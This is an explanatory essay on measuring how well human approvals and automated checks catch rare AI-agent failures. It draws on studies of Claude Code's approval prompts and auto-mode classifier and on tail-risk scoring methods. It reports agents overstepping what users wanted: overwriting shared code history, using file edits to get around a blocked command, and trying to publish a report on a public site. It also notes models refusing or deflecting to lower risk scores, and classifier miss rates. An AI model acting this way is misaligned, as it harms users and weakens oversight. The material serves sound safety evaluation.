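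Detection seems to keep falling as targets become rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered it by about the same amount. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the retailer's example, mistakes appear in 0.2% of requests, but staff read short requests rather than search crowded pictures, so the retailer can't assume that the game's detection rates apply to them.

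In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change significantly. The true shift in reluctance may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people.

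On either account, staff who approve a wrong refund could often have spotted the mistake if they had been looking for one, so teaching them what a wrong refund looks like would help less than changing how often they see one. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Approvals may work similarly, because nearly every careless approval turns out well.

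### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the weapon learns at once that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require the method and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that US screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

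The fictional weapons may also improve detection of real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. They add that its performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps. The authorities may not have known either, since in 2016 the US government's audit office, GAO, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally.

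In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bag images. Threats were common only in the fourth set. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on that set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

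Inserted targets help only with some faults. Becker and colleagues had students look for a T or an O among similar letters. Among the ordinary trials, they mixed extra ones that always contained a target and showed it afterwards. In an experiment with 32 students, the extra trials raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But in another experiment, when the inserted targets were all the same letter, students got no better at finding the other. If the retailer inserted only wrong amounts, its staff might get better at noticing those but not refunds to the wrong customer. Staff might also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected weapons look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

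Inserted mistakes also change the detection rate they are meant to measure. Inserting four a month would double the number of mistakes the retailer's staff see, which might make them more alert than usual. Yet after a year, the retailer would have only 48 results. If staff caught 7 of the 48, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 7% to 27%. The retailer can insert few mistakes and wait for a rough estimate, or it can keep inserting many, as airports do. The insertions are then part of the check, and the cost of running the check should include them.

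Simpler remedies have a poor record in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for a second searcher in later work, and cite a study by Miyazaki in which filming people improved their detection overall without reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved. A retailer considering a five-second delay or a second approver should test it first.

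### One dangerous command per session

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests many people click by reflex, though it also says most requests are probably safe and routine. As with the retailer's log, we can't tell from the approval rate alone how much reflexive clicking there is and how many requests are safe.

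Other evidence suggests that users find the requests tiresome, though people who are tired of requests can still catch the dangerous ones. About 62% of users have at some point turned approvals off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals turned off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure.

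To test human confirmation, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and injected a fault into each session. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it concerned approvals. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

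The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The two checks were therefore not independent, probably because some commands were more obviously dangerous than others. A person who reviews only what the classifier lets through may catch a smaller share of dangerous commands than their overall detection rate suggests.

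Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of that drop may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of these commands even near the start. They may have already had a habit of approving requests, or not understood the commands.

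### How well the testers stand in for users

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They had no data to lose, so they had little reason to worry about a command that deletes a database, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. Users who know their own project might also notice more easily that a command doesn't belong there. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than a tired user.

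Anthropic makes the classifier and chose the commands. If it picked kinds of commands it had designed the classifier to block, the 89% would be higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer requests, because Claude Code is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The study also gives no false alarm rate for either check on the testers' ordinary requests, which matters because even a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

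These objections make the exact figures doubtful, but they would have to be very strong to reverse the ranking on clearly dangerous commands. Even if users on their own projects caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's share.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall without any gain in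 safety.

### A different set of faults gives a different detection rate

Anthropic's earlier report *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

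The classifier first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders whatever it flagged. The first step alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but raised false alarms on 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second step removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history to do so. The classifier detects the overwriting but treats the request as permission for it.

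Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on cases of this kind. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open how much the agent could affect or how much risk it could take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers scored each one against an oracle. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent sometimes used such edits to get much the same effect. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

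| Faults | Check | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | Testers | 13.6% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Classifier | 89% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Classifier | 83% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | Classifier | 30% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | Auto mode | 19% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the spring, for example by showing it whether a command would discard unsaved work, so it might now do better on the ambiguous requests. Still, the detection rate depends on both the check and the faults used to test it. A developer who read only one row of the table could conclude that auto mode catches nearly everything or hardly anything, depending on the row.

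The table has no result for people on the ambiguous requests, and the testers' 13.6% is a poor substitute. Only the user knows whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the copies that colleagues share. The testers had no such knowledge about the commands they saw, and the danger of those commands didn't depend on who read them. An attentive user might therefore do better than the classifier on the cases where it is weakest. The 52 real actions can't be used to test this, because Anthropic collected them partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so they would overstate how often people catch errors.

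### Replacing, thinning out or moving a confirmation

Suppose the retailer finds that its staff catch only 14% of wrong refunds. Each one they miss still costs $600. Removing the confirmation would save staff time but wouldn't prevent those losses, so the retailer should look for a check that catches more of the same faults before removing this one.

Automatic checks can replace human confirmation for some faults. For example, ordinary code can compare refunds with the original sales without fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review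 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and wrote in its March report that auto mode does not replace careful review there. This advice relies on people reading such requests more carefully than the testers did. An organisation can test whether they do by injecting a few faults of its own.

A system can keep human confirmation but ask for it less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests with automatic approval inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. If 1 request in 1,000 was dangerous and all the dangerous ones remained, the rate would rise to 1 in 160. The retailer could similarly ask staff only about refunds that differ from the original sale. If that left 200 requests a month, including all 4 mistakes, 2% of requests would be wrong instead of 0.2%.

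Staff would then have a tenth as many requests to read, and the work on rare targets suggests they would catch a larger share. But fewer requests may not be enough, given the testers' 17% early in a session. Thinning can also go wrong if users do it themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that choosing to always allow an action reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do, and that a sandbox helps only if someone has configured it correctly.

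The content of the confirmation request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often a clearer request would have prevented the damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone. For a refund, the request could put the amount beside the original price, so that a wrong amount stands out even to someone barely reading.

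The retailer could also move the confirmation to an earlier stage. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, which are far fewer and describe the aim of the work in words the user can judge. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, since they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or have changed their minds. Anthropic did not insert dangerous steps into plans to see whether users noticed. The retailer could run that test by adding a wrong step to a small share of plans and making sure the step has no effect if someone approves it.

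A plan also can't show what the agent will do when a step fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A person could have read the plan carefully and approved the upload without ever seeing the attempt to publish. The classifier blocked that attempt because it reviewed the action itself.

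## Scoring that gives rare severe losses their weight

The retailer's developers use fault injection to measure how often each check catches an error. To compare two versions of the agent, they also need a score that reflects how much the remaining errors matter. The table scores a month of 100,000 refunds using five alternatives to ordinary accuracy. The calculations exclude the agent's other mistakes and the cost of running the check, and assume that the 2,000 refunds above $500 fail as often as the rest.

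| Score | No read-back | Read-back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per refund | $0.20 | $0.02 | Someone has to put a price on each failure |
| CVaR, worst 5% of refunds | $4.00 | $0.40 | Often repeats the mean |
| Success on all of four tries | 99.80% | 99.98% | Counts all failures the same |
| Lost refunds above $500 | 1 | 0.1 | Too few cases to compare in a month |
| Limit of 10 lost refunds a month | Broken | Met | Ignores differences on the same side of the limit |

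All five favour the read-back because the month includes 50 silent failures.

### Putting a price on each failure

A retailer of this size can absorb any single loss of $400, so over time the mean loss is close to what it pays. The mean is less suitable for a loss that could bankrupt the company, because it might not survive long enough for good months to make up for a bad one.

The prices are judgements, since nobody knows exactly what it costs when a customer shops elsewhere. But leaving them out amounts to judging that every failure costs the same.

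The developers can work out how wrong a cost estimate would have to be to change their choice. In the earlier comparison, the first release kept the read-back, lost 5 refunds and garbled 100 dates at a cost of $1 each, while the second lost 50 refunds. The first is cheaper as long as a lost refund costs more than about $47, so the $400 estimate could be eight times too high without changing the decision.

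Coarse severity grades are riskier than rough dollar estimates. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade agents' rule violations as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a garbled date is low and a lost refund is high, the two releases score 30 and 50 points of harm, which ranks them correctly. But if the first release garbled 200 dates, it would score 55 and look worse than the second, whose failures cost about nine times as much. The highest grade counts only four times as much as the lowest, so the scale can't represent the gap between a $1 failure and a $400 one.

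### The average of the worst cases

If *X* is the loss on one case, α is the chosen worst fraction of cases and *q* is the smallest loss within that fraction, then the average loss within it is:

CVaR = *q* + (average of max(*X* − *q*, 0) over all cases) ÷ α

The worst 5% of the retailer's month is 5,000 refunds. Without the read-back, these are the 50 failures and 4,950 refunds that went through, so *q* is $0. The average loss is $0.20 over all refunds, so it is $0.20 ÷ 0.05 = $4.00 over the worst 5%. With the read-back, the same calculation gives $0.02 ÷ 0.05 = $0.40.

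CVaR and the mean both fall tenfold. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove that CVaR moves with the mean whenever failures are rarer than the chosen fraction α. The worst 5% then contains every failure, and successes make up the rest. For losses, CVaR is the mean divided by α, or 20 times the mean here.

A developer who compares that figure with the running cost can go wrong, because CVaR counts each lost refund 20 times but the 2-cent running cost only once. If the payment tool failed once in 50,000 refunds, the read-back would lower CVaR by about 14 cents and seem well worth running, although on average it would cost more than it saved.

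A narrower fraction can instead hide the benefit. The 10 worst refunds of the month are all failures without the read-back, and five are failures with it, so CVaR over those 10 falls only from $400 to $200. Over the worst five, CVaR is $400 with or without the read-back.

The developers learn something new from CVaR when losses differ in size or arrive together. Suppose they calculate it per month instead of per refund. If the 50 failures a month occur independently, the worst 5% of months cost about $26,000 each, not far above the average of $20,000. Now suppose the tool's only failure is an outage every 20 months that loses 1,000 refunds. The average is still $20,000 a month, but the worst 5% of months cost $400,000 each. A retailer that could not survive such a month has good reason to look at CVaR.

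The evidence that CVaR changes which model looks best is weaker than its advocates suggest. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used it to compare eleven models, most of them now old, on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models graded the answers for harms such as bias and unreliable information. According to the paper, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its main results for the eleven models include no such pair. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of by mean swaps only one adjacent pair.

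The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45, so the estimates are noisy. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, and Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them.

### Success on every try

Another way to make occasional failures visible is to repeat each task and count it as passed only if every try succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure for agents in τ-bench as pass^*k*, where *k* is the number of tries. An agent that succeeds in 90% of single tries also scores 90% on pass^4 if it always fails the same tenth of tasks, but only about 66% (0.9⁴) if every try has an independent 10% chance of failure.

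*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies a strict version of this rule to questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly on all four tries.

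The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of families on average. All five passed every family when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for one success in four tries, so the failures came more from inconsistency than a lack of ability. A check could therefore help if it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

A model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would pass only about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families. Asking the same model the same question again may therefore repeat the mistake on the questions where a check is most needed.

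These results don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. The test also covers only single answers, with no tools or records to read back. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the 136 families include images, and that misjudged positions and miscounted objects account for over half of the wrong answers.

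For the refund agent, requiring four successes raises the read-back's advantage from 0.045 to 0.18 percentage points. That is still small, and the developers have to run four times as many refunds to measure it.

A score for consistency alone can also rank an agent that always fails above one that usually succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency for each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36, while one that fails all five gets a perfect 1. The measure is useful alongside the success rate but misleading on its own.

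### Keeping severe harm out of the average

Consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues applied to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The others cover how well an agent performs when conditions change, how accurately it predicts its own failures, and safety. The team tested the models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

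Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score but leave out safety, because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. If safety were one of four equal parts of the average, those catastrophes would lower the agent's score by only a quarter of a percentage point, and slightly more consistent behaviour would make up the loss. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so no gain elsewhere can offset a decline in it.

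Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although the models became much more accurate. Safety did improve, and the newest models broke the fewest rules. Severe violations were rare. The most common violations in every model were wrong charges and refunds, which a check against the original sale could catch.

Most models also coped well when the researchers made 20% of operations fail. But those faults included timeouts and error messages, so the result is weak evidence of how models handle silent failures.

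Reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. The agent that causes a catastrophe (severity 1) in 1% of cases therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of cases. If every lost refund has the maximum severity, the retailer's agent scores 0.9995 without the read-back and 0.99995 with it.

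A limit works better if developers state it as an amount of harm, such as 10 lost refunds a month. They also need enough cases to tell whether the agent meets it. If a model commits no severe violations in five runs of each of 26 airline tasks, or 130 runs in total, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. Repeating 26 tasks also gives weaker evidence than running 130 different ones.

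A separate score for high-stakes tasks also has few losses to count. Each month the retailer makes 2,000 refunds above $500 and, at the usual fault rate, loses about one of them. With the read-back, it would lose about one every ten months. The developers would need three months without a loss before they could be reasonably sure that the read-back was helping with these refunds. The separate score can still reveal a problem concentrated in those tasks. If large refunds failed ten times as often as small ones, the overall average would barely move, but the separate score would show about ten losses a month.

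### When refusing improves the score

An agent that refuses every refund would meet any limit on lost refunds and have a CVaR of zero. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that a low risk score in their own results may mean that a model refused or deflected the question instead of answering it safely. They propose excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a set limit, but a model could pass that test without being useful.

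The remedy is to count the cost of unfinished work as a loss. At the earlier figure of $10 for each refund that staff have to settle, an agent that hands every refund to staff has a mean loss of $10 per refund and a CVaR of $10, both worse than the $0.20 and $4.00 for the agent without a read-back.

The result still depends on the fraction chosen. Over the worst 1% of refunds, CVaR is $20 for the agent without a read-back and still $10 for the one that refuses everything, so refusing everything looks safer. The developers should report the mean loss and the share of completed refunds next to any tail score.

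### Finding failures to score

None of these scores can make up for failures missing from the test data. In a test of 500 refunds, CVaR averages the losses on the worst 25. Most tests of this size contain no silent failure, so CVaR is zero with or without the read-back. Without the read-back, a single failure raises it to $400 ÷ 25 = $16, so no test of this size can give a figure close to the true value of $4.

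The developers can improve their chances of finding failures by sampling more heavily where they expect them, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose they have no settlement file but can check 1,000 past refunds by hand, all from before they added the read-back. They suspect that refunds to one bank's cards are more likely to fail. This bank receives 2% of all refunds, and in fact 40 of the 50 monthly failures involve it. A random sample would include only about 20 of its refunds and would probably contain no failures. The developers instead check 500 of the bank's refunds and 500 others, and find 10 failures in the first group and none in the second.

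Ten failures in 1,000 refunds would suggest a fault rate of 1%, which is 20 times too high. To correct this, the developers weight each group's rate by its share of all refunds:

0.02 × (10 ÷ 500) + 0.98 × (0 ÷ 500) = 0.0004

That is 1 in 2,500, close to the true rate of 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 2,500, the estimated mean loss is $0.16 and CVaR is $3.20.

The estimate is slightly low because it misses the failures at other banks, which affect only about 1 refund in 9,800. The 500 refunds in the second group were all clean, but by the rule of three the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, which would make the overall rate about 15 times the estimate. Oversampling measured the risk that the developers suspected but barely reduced the uncertainty about the rest.

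Importance sampling, the general form of this method, weights each sampled case by its probability in live use divided by its probability in the test. The weights here are 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 for the suspect bank and 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 for the other banks. One chance failure at another bank would therefore count as much as 49 at the suspect bank and raise the estimated fault rate to about 1 in 420. If the developers guess wrongly about where failures occur, the method can be less accurate than random sampling.

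A good guess about where failures are likely can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular prompt. For most prompts, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues concentrated on maths problems where models were likely to fail, and could distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9%. Some failed up to 2.4 times as often as others.

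Bourigault and colleagues' method uses a small pilot to estimate which steps of a process contribute most to the uncertainty in CVaR, then assigns the remaining tests to those steps. A short pilot may miss a rare failure, in which case the method assigns too few tests to the step that causes it. In simulations based on recorded answers from six language models, which reviewed their own answers to exam questions, the method did worse for two of the models than testing all steps equally. Assigning half of the tests according to how often the process reaches each step cut the mean squared error for both models to less than a tenth of that from equal testing.

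The retailer's developers could similarly reserve part of their sample for ordinary refunds. Bourigault and colleagues also found that targeting the tail gave no advantage when failures were rarer than the chosen fraction. On financial questions where errors were rare, a method that targeted the mean did as well or better.

A stable average can also hide which tasks are risky. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small model 5,694 prompts designed to test its safety. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with 5 responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but a developer who stopped there would have missed about half of the prompts that needed a safeguard.

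They then used the first 5 responses to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 25% of the hidden failures, about 2.5 times what random selection would find. Choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well. Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors, because the automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of responses, and with 150 responses to grade, it had many chances to raise a false alarm.

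### Extrapolating from near misses

Sampling methods need at least some failures, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures from near misses. It estimates the probability that each test prompt will draw a harmful response, even if the model has not given one yet, and examines how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

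In an invented example, the riskiest of 10 prompts has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of a harmful response, the riskiest of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance. Each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has about a 1 in 3 chance. A developer could therefore forecast a serious problem from 1,000 prompts without having seen a failure.

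Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to the ten highest probabilities in each test and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried for this kind of request, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

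The forecasts assume that the test contains the same kinds of prompts as live use. If a rare kind of prompt causes the worst failures and is missing from the test, the curve describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that forecasts can be too low when this happens. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to show a large error.

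The paper proposes training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst risks. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The approach is interesting for a developer who trains the model, but the retailer can't retrain its payment provider's software.

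In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the frequency of rare failures, such as extremely long answers, in stages. They run a batch of prompts, keep those that produce the longest answers, and generate variations whose answers are also above the length cutoff. Then they repeat the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach lengths that occur once in 1,000 prompts. They obtained estimates for 12 models, some with as few as 200 test runs. But they generated the prompts at random from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially with the choice of that model. They warn against treating the results as failure rates in live use.

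Both the forecasts and the staged method need a measure of how close each case came to failure. If the tool either stores a refund or silently fails to, that result doesn't show how close a stored refund came to being lost. The developers might still be able to use the time the payment system takes to record each refund. If the slowest refund in 100 takes 4 seconds and the slowest in 1,000 takes 8, they could estimate how often a refund would exceed a 30-second limit and be lost. That forecast would miss failures with any other cause, and a sample from a week without outages would give them no information about outages.

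The developers can test such a forecast by writing it down in advance. Williams and colleagues recommend this for their simulations of live use, so that developers can compare the predicted rate of misbehaviour with what users later encounter. They consider agents with tools the hardest case, because a faithful simulation may have to reconstruct outside records that keep changing. The retailer's forecast is easier to check if it can get the card company's settlement file. It could predict how many refunds will be lost in the coming month, then count them a few days after the month ends.

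## Deciding whether a check can be removed

Once the retailer's developers have estimated how often refunds fail, how many failures the read-back catches and what each one costs, they can calculate whether the read-back is worth keeping. Without it, errors cost an average of *p* × *L* per task. With it, the errors it misses still cost *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, and the retailer also pays the running cost *c* and an average of *a* per task for false alarms. Subtracting one from the other gives the value of the check:

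net value per task = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c* − *a*

The table applies the formula to a month of 100,000 refunds. The operating log contained 15 false alarms, and staff can resolve each for about $10.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | 45 of 50 failed refunds × $400 | $18,000 |
| Running cost | 100,000 × $0.02 | −$2,000 |
| False alarms | 15 × $10 | −$150 |
| Net value | | $15,850 |

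### The break-even fault rate

A check saves exactly as much as it costs when its net value is zero. Solving for *p* gives the break-even fault rate:

*p* = (*c* + *a*) ÷ (*d* × *L*)

Without false alarms, this is $0.02 ÷ $360, or 1 in 18,000. False alarms raise it slightly, to about 1 in 16,700. The retailer's actual rate of 1 in 2,000 is far above both.

Suppose the payment provider repairs its tool and the failures seem to stop. By the rule of three, the developers need about 54,000 refunds without a fault, which takes about 16 days, before they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 18,000. Running the read-back for that long costs $1,080, less than the cost of three lost refunds, so they have little reason to decide sooner.

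This record has to come from an oracle, such as the card company's settlement file. The developers can still decide with only the read-back's confirmed catches, because an error that the read-back misses costs the same whether or not the check runs. Confirmed catches occur at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the read-back breaks even when that rate equals *c* ÷ *L*, or 1 in 20,000. The developers therefore need 60,000 refunds without a confirmed catch before removing the read-back, and they don't need to know the detection rate.

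Both figures assume that failures occur independently. If the tool's only failures are outages that lose 1,000 refunds each, the read-back breaks even at one outage every 15 years. The developers would need 45 years without an outage to be confident that the true rate was lower. In practice, they would have to rely on other evidence, such as how the provider's system handles a lost connection.

### Deming's rule for inspecting parts

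The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a simpler version of this calculation for factory parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his rule that a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above *k*₁ ÷ *k*₂, and none if it is below. Here *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one.

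In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have broken even if 1% of circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. The company tested all 60 circuits in each set and lost almost $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking would have broken even at one mistake per 2,000 transactions. The actual rate was one per 1,000, so the store was right to check every transaction.

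Deming's rule follows from the break-even formula if inspection catches every defect and never raises a false alarm. The rule recommends inspecting either every part or none because each part has the same chance of being defective and costs the same to inspect, so if inspecting one is worthwhile, inspecting all of them is.

The rule also assumes that the factory tests the finished product before shipping it, so a bad part costs no more than a repair. The refund agent may have no such final test, so its errors can reach the customer.

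The decision also assumes that the defect rate is stable. Papadakis, who worked on manufacturing quality systems, calls it critical that the factory monitor the process continuously and exclude batches made while something was wrong. For the same reason, SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process remains stable. An agent's tools can change with any software update, so a fault rate measured before the update may no longer apply.

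Deming's goal was to improve the process until inspection could stop. Papadakis describes several cases in which manufacturers did not achieve this over a long period and had to continue full inspection indefinitely.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The developers don't know *p*, *d* or *L* exactly, so the table varies one at a time and keeps the others at their usual values. The ranges for *p* and *d* come from the month's log, and the range for *L* is invented.

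| Quantity | Plausible range | Net value per month | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 1,500 | $11,200 to $21,900 | 1 in 16,700 |
| Detection rate | 79% to 96% | $13,650 to $17,050 | 11% |
| Loss per error | $20 to $1,000 | −$1,250 to $42,850 | $48 |

Only the loss from a failed refund could change the decision. It might be $20 if the accounts department repairs nearly every failed refund the next morning, or $1,000 if many of the customers never return. The developers should therefore find out what happened to customers whose refunds failed in the past, rather than inject another thousand faults to estimate the detection rate more precisely.

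A team without a log should measure the fault rate before deciding whether to remove the read-back. If it knew only that 500 test refunds had gone through, the fault rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.6%, and the read-back could be worth anything from −$2,150 to more than $200,000 a month.

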